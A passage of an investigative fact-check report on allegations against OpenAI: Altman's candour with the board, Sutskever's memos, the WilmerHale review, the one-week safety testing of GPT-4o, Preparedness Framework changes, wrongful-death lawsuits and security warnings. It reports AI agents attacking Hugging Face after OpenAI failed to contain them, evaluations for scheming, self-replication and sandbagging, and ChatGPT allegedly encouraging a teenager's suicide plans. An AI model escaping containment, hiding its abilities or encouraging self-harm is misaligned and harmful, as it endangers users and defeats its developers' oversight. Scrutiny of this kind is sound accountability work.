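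Neither explanation addresses Toner's complaint that Altman had not told the board. OpenAI began its 2024 statement with "As previously communicated" but did not say to whom. Zilis raised a different conflict of interest, a possible deal with the fusion company Helion, in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. She thought it strange to place a major bet on such a speculative technology. Her evidence on Helion does not show whether she knew who owned the fund.

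The best evidence would be Altman's written disclosures of his outside interests and the minutes of the meeting at which the directors discussed the fund, if they ever did. But even OpenAI's minutes can be disputed. The New Yorker reports that notes made at the time show the director Holden Karnofsky voting against the creation of the for-profit arm, while the official minutes record him as abstaining. OpenAI says several employees remember an abstention. Without these documents or another first-hand account, the claim that Altman hid his ownership from the directors is **unverifiable**.

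Toner linked the fund to a wider claim, that Altman had constantly presented himself to the directors as independent, with no financial interest in the company. At trial, he confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government. In 2023 he had told a Senate committee that he had "no equity in OpenAI", and Tech Brew reports that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested this had misled the senators. A person can have a financial interest without owning shares directly. If Altman told the directors he had no financial interest, as Toner remembers, that was inaccurate, though the stake may have been too small to influence him.

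The New Yorker describes another arrangement that directors learned about late. When Altman became chief executive, he agreed to resign if Brockman and Sutskever both thought it necessary. All three men confirmed to the magazine that the pact existed, although Brockman called it informal and Altman disputed that he had agreed to it in exchange for the job. It would have given two of his subordinates a power that legally belonged to the whole board. The magazine reports that the board was alarmed to discover the pact but names no director as the source, so the pact's existence is much better established than its concealment from the board.

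### Sutskever's memos

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever sent a long memo about Altman to three outside directors: Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. It opened by accusing Altman of lying habitually, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that one or more of the directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had already told them. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about his conduct "disappear".

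People describe the memo as 52 pages or about 70, and both figures are probably right. The memo about Altman, which lawyers used as Exhibit 19 at the deposition, is 52 pages. Sutskever also wrote a memo criticising Brockman, which his lawyers had not handed over by then. The New Yorker, which reviewed both, wrote of some seventy pages of messages and personnel documents. If that total covers both memos, the one about Brockman is roughly 18 pages, but the magazine may have been counting the material Sutskever collected instead of the finished memos.

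Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in Exhibit 19 came from Mira Murati, and Eddy asked him about several episodes to find out what other evidence he had.

| Episode in the memo | Where Sutskever got it | Further checks |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreporting the legal department's view of a safety review | Murati, who supplied all the screenshots | He did not speak to the lawyer, Jason Kwon |
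| Y Combinator pushing Altman out | Murati, passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap | He did not speak to Lightcap |
| Stripe, a payments company, having "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | He did not ask Brockman |
| "Subtle retaliation" after Murati criticised Altman | Murati's written feedback and other screenshots | He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who attended their meetings |
| Altman setting Murati against Daniela Amodei, a former colleague | Murati | None that he described |
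| Altman giving Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would run | His own experience | He was present for his side of it |

Sutskever said he had not spoken to the people he named because "it didn't occur to me", and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. In the memo, he suggested that the directors talk to other people, such as the research executive Bob McGrew, but he did not know whether anyone had. He also said the process leading to the firing was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

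These are serious weaknesses in a document that contributed to Altman's five-day removal as chief executive. Still, Sutskever did not retract the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, and described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". Third-hand information can also be true, and The New Yorker's interviews with several people at Y Combinator, along with documents it saw from the time, indicated that Altman's departure was not entirely mutual. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him.

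Sutskever testified that he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had been waiting for a board less friendly to Altman, so he was not an impartial investigator when he wrote the memo. By the deposition, he owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He had reason to exaggerate in 2023 and to soften his account in 2025, but he made the same main accusation both times.

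The memo was written before the public dispute, but it mainly records what Sutskever believed at the time. Only the messages it includes are records of the events themselves. The episodes Eddy examined also concern what Altman told his executives more than what he told the board. They support the charge that he was unreliable, but add no evidence for Toner's claims about ChatGPT and the fund.

### Who is repeating whom

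Toner's evidence has two parts with different origins. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reproduces her sworn explanation of the firing. She cited Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight and his manipulation of board processes. She also cited concerns that two members of his inner management team, evidently Sutskever and Murati, had brought to the directors. Toner and McCauley therefore relied on Sutskever for the management problems, and he had relied largely on Murati, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to.

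DW reports that Molo confronted Altman with a former director's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying", and with seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy. The seven did not all reach that view independently. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her is first-hand, as is Sutskever's about Pachocki, and Toner and Zilis each knew for herself whether she had heard about ChatGPT. But much of the remaining agreement consists of opinions that colleagues formed after talking to one another.

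Some evidence of the wider pattern comes from outside this circle. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic, kept private notes for years, which The New Yorker has seen. In them, he described finding a clause in the 2019 Microsoft deal that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. By his account, Altman denied the clause existed, even after Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman does not remember this. Amodei is a competitor with an obvious grievance, but he wrote the notes before Murati's complaints of 2023, so he can't have been repeating them. However, his notes concern Altman's honesty with a colleague, not with the board.

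Sue Yoon, another former director, gave a more sympathetic explanation. She told The New Yorker that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but a man who could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches. If she is right, Altman could have given the directors a good deal of false information while believing it himself. Yoon also thought the board lacked experience. An email from McCauley to her fellow directors, which said the board should be "increasing its level of scrutiny", suggests that at least one of them saw the problem before the firing.

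### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors agreed to give up their seats only if there was an investigation. OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale and announced the outcome in March 2024, in a post of about 800 words on the company's website. The firm had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. It found a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. It also concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct had not required dismissal. Altman kept his job and soon rejoined the board.

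OpenAI also said the dismissal did not result from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. That list omits statements to directors, which were the whole of Toner's complaint. What OpenAI published about the review is therefore consistent with Altman having misled the board.

The directors who received the findings were Bret Taylor, the new chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary. People involved in the review told The New Yorker that WilmerHale briefed the two men orally and never wrote a report, partly on the advice of their personal lawyers. Taylor did not dispute this, and told the magazine that, given the oral briefings, there had been "no need for a formal written report". The absence of a written report is **confirmed**, because Taylor was best placed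 to know and acknowledged it.

Companies sometimes avoid written findings because a report can create legal liability, so the lack of one doesn't show that OpenAI had something to hide. But this was a public scandal at a charity. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow, who reported the New Yorker story, contrasts the OpenAI review with WilmerHale's investigations of the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom, which produced hundreds of published pages. Uber released a 13-page summary of an outside investigation in 2017.

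Six people close to the OpenAI review told The New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Some said the lawyers did not at first contact important people at the company, and one employee believed the aim was to acquit Altman. Others involved said much of the effort went into looking for clear crimes. Some of the lawyers defended the review as an "independent, careful, comprehensive review that followed the facts wherever they led". Taylor also called it thorough and independent.

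Taylor's own independence is open to question. While negotiating his return, Altman texted Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to propose a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, "and then bret handles the investigation". This is roughly what happened. McCauley testified that she had worried about Taylor's deference to Altman when Taylor was previously a candidate for the board. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

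The claim that every director who joined after Altman's return received the oral briefing on the findings is **contested**. Altman told The New Yorker he believed they all had, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". A dated list of the briefings would settle the question.

An oral review can still have some value. If WilmerHale had found embezzlement or a forged document, the new directors would have taken an enormous risk by keeping Altman, so their decision to keep him is modest evidence that it found nothing of that kind. But the review cannot refute a specific claim unless someone discloses the relevant finding. If the lawyers had found an email telling the directors about ChatGPT, Taylor could have mentioned it in one sentence when Toner went public. Instead, he told the podcast that he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues"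 and pointed to the review. Zilis complained at trial that the firm had never told the public what really happened, and she and the company's other critics are right about that.

### Altman and Taylor in court

Altman and Taylor both testified on 12 May 2026. Reports of Taylor's testimony cover the takeover offer from a group led by Musk's company xAI, and he does not seem to have discussed WilmerHale's review in any detail. The judge had already kept the review's findings from the jury. Taylor's public defence of the review therefore remains a statement to journalists, and no opposing lawyer is known to have questioned him about it.

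Most of the questions Altman faced about his honesty were too broad to be useful. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. Lopatto and Field report that Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge told him to move on. Altman could answer such questions with a general denial, which would have been much harder if he had been asked which directors he told about ChatGPT and on what date.

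Altman testified that the directors who dismissed him told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to explain further. This criticism is fair, because he could not answer an accusation without knowing what it was. WilmerHale also faulted the old board for giving him no chance to respond. Altman told the jury, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board.

People on a call between Altman and the directors soon after his firing told The New Yorker that, when pressed to admit a pattern of deception, he replied, "I can't change my personality." One director took this as an admission that he lied and would keep lying. Altman does not recall the exchange, and suggested he might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. No recording of the call is public, and the remark could about as easily refer to a habit of avoiding conflict as to a habit of lying.

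The claim that Altman knowingly misled the directors is **unverifiable**. His sworn denial is too general to contradict any particular example, and the examples lack records showing what he told the board and what he knew at the time. The allegation as a whole is **partly confirmed** because the outside directors learned of ChatGPT only after its launch.

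## The safety testing of GPT-4o before its release

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that accepts text, sound and images, on 13 May 2024. It was the first major model to go through the Preparedness Framework, the safety rules OpenAI had introduced in December 2023. In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date in advance, and that the staff who tested for catastrophic risks had to fit their work into one week.

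GPT-4o went through a review, unlike the releases that allegedly bypassed the deployment safety board. The dispute is about how much time the reviewers had and who decided how much they got.

### A single week of tests

The Post's article, which the Sun Journal reprinted in full, relies on three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. They said that members of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the new tests, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Employees complained about the schedule even though they expected the model to pass. They objected to how OpenAI treated the process rather than to the model, as Rosie Campbell did about the Indian test of GPT-4.

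Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, responded that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, spoke anonymously and confirmed that the evaluations had taken place in a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

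He also said that in April, realising that time would be short, he agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. By his account, the team began dry runs a few weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

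The best evidence for the allegation therefore comes from OpenAI itself. The representative was anonymous, but he was defending the tests and had no reason to invent a weakness in them. Held promised more time for testing in future, which suggests that there had been too little. The fallback plan implies that the date came first, because bad results would have changed which version OpenAI launched rather than when it launched. The allegation that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date is **confirmed**.

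The same plan also counts in OpenAI's favour, because testers can report bad news more easily when the company has a safer version ready to launch. The published test results offer some help in judging whether a week was enough.

### The tests in the system card

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) came out on 8 August, 87 days after the launch and a few weeks after the Post's article. At the time, the framework covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, and OpenAI rated each as low, medium, high or critical.

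| Risk | Main test | Result | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 172 tasks from hacking competitions, with ten attempts at each | Solved 19% of high-school tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
| Biological threats | Experts and novices answered questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse | Too little help to reach the medium threshold | Low |
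| Persuasion | Articles and chatbots on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers | No more persuasive overall, but ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons | Medium, by a small margin |
| Autonomy | 100 attempts at tasks such as setting up a copy of an AI model on a rented server | Completed some steps but never a whole task | Low |

A model's overall rating was the highest of its four category ratings, which for GPT-4o was medium. OpenAI's rules allowed the company to release a model whose score with safeguards in place was medium or below.

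More than 100 people from outside the company also took part in red teaming. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages, and worked in four phases from early March to late June. That gave them about ten weeks before the launch and six after it. Testing after the launch makes sense because OpenAI released only the model's text output in May and held back its voice feature, which the last phase tested in an iPhone app. If these dates are right, the popular claim that OpenAI did all its safety testing of GPT-4o in a week is wrong. The week applied to the tests for catastrophic risk, and perhaps only to the last round of them, since OpenAI writes that it ran these tests throughout the model's development with "a final sweep before model launch".

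Two independent organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, METR and Apollo Research, examined GPT-4o after the text version was public. METR gave it 77 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. Apollo tested for the abilities a model would need to scheme against its developers, and thought GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. These results are reassuring, but they came too late to influence the decision to launch.

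### How long the tests took

The card gives calendar dates for the external red teaming but none for the four sets of tests in the table. Readers can see that OpenAI gave the model 172 hacking tasks, but they can't tell from the scores whether the staff had two days or two months to run the tests.

To test the voice feature's persuasiveness, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and questioned them again a week later. The study must have lasted more than a week, so OpenAI either started it before the compressed week of testing or finished it afterwards. Finishing it afterwards would have been safe, because the voice feature was not part of the May release.

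Hurried testing can also affect the scores, because a model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities, for example by building it better tools or training it for the task. OpenAI writes that it tried a variety of methods but does not say how long it spent on them. More time would probably not have mattered much for hacking, because GPT-4o solved none of the college-level tasks and so was far from being a dangerous hacker. Time matters more when a result is close to a threshold, as it was for persuasion.

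System cards are also a poor source of evidence about disagreement among staff. OpenAI writes in the GPT-4o card that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and recommended the ratings, but does not mention the employees' complaints or the warning that the group would have little time. The preparedness representative had acknowledged the time pressure only weeks earlier, so its absence from the card does not show that the testing was unhurried.

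The test logs would be better evidence, since they should record when each run started and finished. It would also help to know when the testers received the final model and when the Safety Advisory Group received their results. Emails asking for more time, and the replies, would show who decided that a week was enough.

### The later report on persuasion

In September 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the project, that an analysis done after the launch had found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion. If so, the hurried tests missed something that a slower process might have caught. OpenAI's published position is that the model rated medium and was therefore safe to release under the framework.

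The two accounts may not conflict. GPT-4o's text results did cross the limit between low and medium, as OpenAI had published in August, but this had no effect on the release. A model that crossed the next limit, between medium and high, could not be released until safeguards had lowered its score.

The published results don't suggest that GPT-4o came near that second limit. If it and the professional writers were equally persuasive, and any lead counted, the model would be ahead in about six of the 12 comparisons by chance. It was ahead in three. Its voice conversations shifted opinions 65 per cent as much as conversations with a human did, and little of the effect remained a week later. But OpenAI chose which results to publish, and the later analysis is not public, so the claim that GPT-4o was too persuasive to release under the company's own rules is **unverifiable**.

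### Changes to the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI called the December 2023 framework a beta version and promised in it to track each risk before and after safeguards. The framework doesn't appear to have set a minimum number of days for testing, so a rushed test could comply with it, and GPT-4o did comply based on its published scores. The *First Amended Complaint* in a lawsuit discussed below points out that the framework called for outside auditors for high-risk systems, but OpenAI had rated GPT-4o medium risk.

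On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the new framework no longer distinguishes low from medium risk and focuses on whether a model reaches "high" or "critical". OpenAI also moved several dangers, including a model's ability to hide what it can do, into a new group for further research.

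OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would deal with persuasion by other means, such as restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Had OpenAI released GPT-4o under these rules, the model would have received no persuasion rating.

The new version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

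Fortune (2025) found experts divided over OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework. Some praised its clearer categories and attention to new threats, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi warned readers not to rely on OpenAI's own list of changes because it was incomplete.

OpenAI may have dropped persuasion because GPT-4o had failed the test or because the category had turned out not to be useful. Companies drop rules for both reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had a 30 per cent chance of dropping the category if GPT-4o had broken the limit and a 20 per cent chance if it had not. The news would then raise a reader's belief in a breach from 50 to 60 per cent. An internal memo giving the reason for the change could move it much further. Without one, the right test of the May 2024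 launch is the rules that applied at the time.

The clause about rival developers is a little more informative about OpenAI's motive, but not about its compliance. In it, OpenAI accepts that a competitor's release could affect its own safety requirements. This makes it more plausible that competition influenced the GPT-4o schedule, but it is not evidence of what happened that spring.

OpenAI has added to the framework and said it will change it, but does not seem to have published a third version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit Californian and European law and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation". That August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way. In July, OpenAI's experimental AI agents had attacked Hugging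 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an unreleased model called Astra was approaching the critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level. The company was still applying the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the team that tested GPT-4o had been closed, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

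### The Raine lawsuit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They say ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, drew him away from his family and encouraged his plans. They also blame the rushed launch, and one section of their *First Amended Complaint* is titled "The Seven-Day Safety Review That Failed Adam".

A complaint sets out what the people suing hope to prove, and lawyers write it before they have seen most of the other side's documents. The Raines' lawyers state that they rely on "information and belief" for everything outside the family's own knowledge. Much of their account of the testing comes from the Post, but some of it goes beyond what the Post reported.

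| Claim in the complaint | Source the complaint gives | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI did the safety evaluation in one week | "Reports" | OpenAI's representative confirmed this for the tests of catastrophic risk |
| OpenAI had planned months of evaluation | "Reports" | The Post's article mentions no such plan |
| Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day | None | The Post reported only that OpenAI's leaders had set a May date |
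| Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming | None | The Post reported complaints but no decision by Altman |

The last two claims would make the allegation much more serious, because they would mean that the chief executive chose to override his own safety staff, not only that the schedule was tight. They may be true, and the Raines' lawyers may have sources they have not named, but both claims are **unverifiable** on the public evidence.

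Some details in the complaint are unreliable. The lawyers write that every director who fired Altman was forced out, but Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. They also quote William Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work right after describing the GPT-4o launch. Saunders had resigned in February 2024, before the May tests, so he was describing earlier products.

The Raines' strongest argument about testing relies on a later OpenAI document, the system card for GPT-5 (August 2025). According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on requests for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with single questions, but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several exchanges. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts", although people use ChatGPT for long conversations.

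The lawyers' claim goes a bit too far. OpenAI says the outside red teamers held multi-turn conversations with GPT-4o in three of their four phases, and that self-harm was among the topics they covered. But red teaming is exploratory and does not produce a score for each kind of harm, so the lawyers could still be right about the scored tests. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". That admission doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in May 2024, or that a few more weeks of testing would have revealed the problem.

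A larger gap in the argument is that none of the compressed tests measured how ChatGPT responds to a suicidal teenager. They covered hacking, biological weapons, political persuasion and autonomous AI, and the preparedness team could have spent six months on them without finding the fault the Raines describe. The Raines' case needs evidence that OpenAI also hurried its tests for self-harm and emotional dependence. OpenAI did notice the issue of emotional dependence, reporting in the GPT-4o system card that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together", and calling for further study.

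According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI argued in its defence that Adam had broken the terms of use, which barred unsupervised minors and conversations about suicide, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, told CNBC that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it "rushed to market without full testing".

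### Later suits and the search for records

Other families' lawyers have repeated the claim in nearly the same words. The *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), brought by a mother after her daughter's suicide, and the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) both state that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. Both also use the Post's quotation about the launch party. The Lines complaint adds remarks by Ilya Sutskever and Murati about Altman's honesty, which don't concern how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. Even if a dozen lawsuits repeat the claim, the evidence in them is still one newspaper article and whatever the lawyers added to it.

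These suits could still produce better records than Musk's did. In a product liability case, plaintiffs must show that a product was defective or that its maker was careless, so the test logs and schedules for GPT-4o are directly relevant. Their lawyers can demand these in discovery and question the preparedness team under oath, and they could ask Murati about the fallback plan.

The lawsuits have progressed slowly. In February 2026 Judge Stephen M. Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court agreed to coordinate 12 of the cases and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes the Raines' suit. MLex describes all 12 as wrongful-death suits, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)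 quotes a motion that described only five of the eight cases it discussed that way. In the others, plaintiffs say that ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives in other ways, such as by reinforcing delusions.

The group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit while the state cases went ahead. That ruling was procedural, and neither court appears to have decided anything about the testing of GPT-4o.

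The evidence made public so far in the lawsuits consists mainly of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI gave the court Adam Raine's chat transcripts under seal, and in December 2025 it wrote that his family had chosen to keep only part of them secret. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, said that ChatGPT had used the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" 32 times in three sessions with the boy. Transcripts can show how the model behaved with one person, but not how long OpenAI tested it or who asked for more time. No internal schedule, test log or sworn testimony about the May 2024 tests seems to have come out of any of the suits.

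*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight more suits, which state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026. The states, citing whistleblowers, accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims and hurrying from one model to the next without enough testing. These suits are pleadings too, and they share long identical passages.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November with a suit over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies, but the case concerns its testing of experimental models in 2026. He also writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the families' lawyers may have to fight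 for the GPT-4o test logs even after a judge allows them to request the records.

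## Security warnings and disputed reasons for dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team for about a year before the company fired him in April 2024. In June he said publicly that OpenAI's security had been badly inadequate, that he had warned members of its board in a memo, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denies that his warnings led to his dismissal.

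Many people at OpenAI could see how well the company protected its technology, and one of them later described its security to the US Senate. But very few can have known why the company fired Aschenbrenner, and he is the only one of them who has spoken about it at length.

### Aschenbrenner's account and OpenAI's

Woo and Palazzolo first reported, in the technology publication The Information, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Their source was one unnamed person, and it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked. A month later Hetzner (2024), in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, described Aschenbrenner as "reportedly fired for leaking information" without adding a second source.

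Aschenbrenner gave his side on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 4 June 2024. By his account, events ran as follows:

1. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI could not protect its models and research secrets from foreign spies, and showed it to colleagues and some of the company's leaders.
2. A few weeks later there was a serious security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of directors.
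3. The directors pressed management about security. Management was unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.
4. Some time later, a lawyer for OpenAI questioned him about his views on AI progress and his team's loyalty, and the company searched his files.
5. The search showed that he had sent a document to three outside researchers, and OpenAI fired him.

NDTV quotes his description of the document as a brainstorm on the "preparedness, safety, and security measures" that AGI would require. He said he had wanted feedback on it, and "That's the leak." He also said that he had removed the sensitive details before sharing it, and that OpenAI's researchers often shared safety ideas with outsiders in this way.

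OpenAI's main reply on the record came a month later, in a statement to The New York Times by a spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois.

| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The warning | He told directors in a memo that security was far too weak | He raised concerns, which the company appreciated, but he describes its security wrongly |
| Reaction to the memo | A formal warning, in which human resources called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", as Futurism reports | No known public reply |
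| The leak | He shared his own ideas, with nothing sensitive in them | By his account, the company told him the document contained sensitive information |
| The reason for the dismissal | OpenAI told him that the memo was a major reason | His concerns did not lead to his departure |

News reports of the interview differed on why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* emphasized the memo, while NDTV also reported that OpenAI had told him the leak was the reason. Aschenbrenner said the company told him the memo was why it was firing him for the leak instead of giving him another warning.

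### The 2023 intrusion

On 4 July 2024 Cade Metz reported in The New York Times that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Metz's sources were two people familiar with the incident.

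OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack in April 2023 and also informed the board. According to Metz, they did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and reported it to the board before Aschenbrenner joined. She disputed his description of it but accepted that it had happened. The claim that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages is **confirmed**.

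The intrusion supports part of what Aschenbrenner said about security. His memo covered research secrets as well as finished models, and a private forum about new technology is an obvious place to find such secrets. If a lone hacker could read the forum, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too.

But the hacker did not steal a model, and there is no public evidence that a foreign state was involved. A single break-in is also weak evidence of whether OpenAI was worse protected than its competitors, because well-defended companies get hacked too. When Aschenbrenner called security badly inadequate, he was judging it against what a company in OpenAI's position should have had.

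The dates also conflict. Metz treated the intrusion as the incident Aschenbrenner had alluded to on the podcast. Aschenbrenner said his incident came a few weeks after he wrote an internal memo, so he must already have been working at OpenAI. But Bourgeois said the company had dealt with the intrusion before Aschenbrenner arrived.

There may have been two incidents, only one of which is public. Or Aschenbrenner may have misremembered the order, or meant that he heard about an old intrusion after he wrote the memo. OpenAI's dated internal list of security incidents would show which explanation is right. A second incident is **unverifiable** from public evidence.

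### William Saunders's testimony

William Saunders, who left OpenAI's Superalignment team in February 2024, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September that year. He said that for long periods the company had weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get around its access controls and steal its most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4.

Metz reported that an outside hacker had read messages, whereas Saunders described insiders who could have taken the models. If he was right, a foreign government could have obtained the models without breaking in, by recruiting or blackmailing one of several hundred people.

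Saunders is a good witness on this subject because he was describing access that he himself could have abused, and lying to Congress is a crime. He was also campaigning for stronger whistleblower protections, so he had a reason to choose striking examples. But OpenAI could check this example against its own records, and it does not appear to have specifically denied it.

But he was not in charge of security and may not have known about every safeguard. A company can fail to prevent a theft and still have a good chance of catching the thief, for instance by monitoring large transfers of data. He also did not say that anyone had stolen a model.

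Aschenbrenner's account does not quite provide independent support for Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could get past OpenAI's access controls. The two men worked on the same team and may have learned of the same problems from each other. Aschenbrenner also gave a general opinion of OpenAI's defences in the interview and did not make this specific claim. The claim is probably true, but verifying it would require reports from security tests carried out at the time or the internal requests to fix the weaknesses. Those documents would also show how long the "long periods" were.

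### What OpenAI's later security measures imply

OpenAI has tightened its security since Aschenbrenner left. In June 2024 it appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the US National Security Agency, to its board. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited which employees could see sensitive projects and restricted physical and computer access to its most valuable technology.

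OpenAI had more to protect in 2025 than in 2023, and more people wanted to steal it. The Financial Times connected the stricter rules with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a strong rival model in January 2025 and which OpenAI accused of copying from its models. OpenAI might have made the same changes even if its security in 2023 had been adequate, so they are not necessarily an admission that the critics were right.

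US federal courts take a similar view of repairs. If someone falls on a staircase and the owner then installs a handrail, the injured person generally cannot use the handrail to prove that the owner was careless. The rule exists partly to avoid discouraging repairs and partly because a repair is weak evidence of earlier fault.

A dated record of OpenAI fixing the specific weaknesses Saunders described would confirm that they had existed until then. The security measures made public so far are too general to confirm this. They are consistent with what he and Aschenbrenner said, but support it only weakly.

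The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is also weak evidence about the situation in 2023, because it happened three years later and resulted from OpenAI's failure to contain its own AI agents.

### Why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner

Both sides agree that Aschenbrenner raised concerns and dispute only why OpenAI dismissed him. The best evidence for his version is his own report of what the company told him. It is specific, and he volunteered facts that don't help him, namely that he had shared the document and that OpenAI had accused him of being unforthcoming when it investigated.

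He also had reasons to stress the memo. On the day of the interview he published a long series of essays on the future of AI, in which he argued that AI companies were failing to guard their secrets. That argument would be more persuasive if readers believed OpenAI had fired him for making it rather than for leaking. According to Fortune (2025), he later turned the essays into the investment thesis of a hedge fund. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, introduced the story as the details of the firing "at least according to Leopold", which fairly warns readers that the account is his own.

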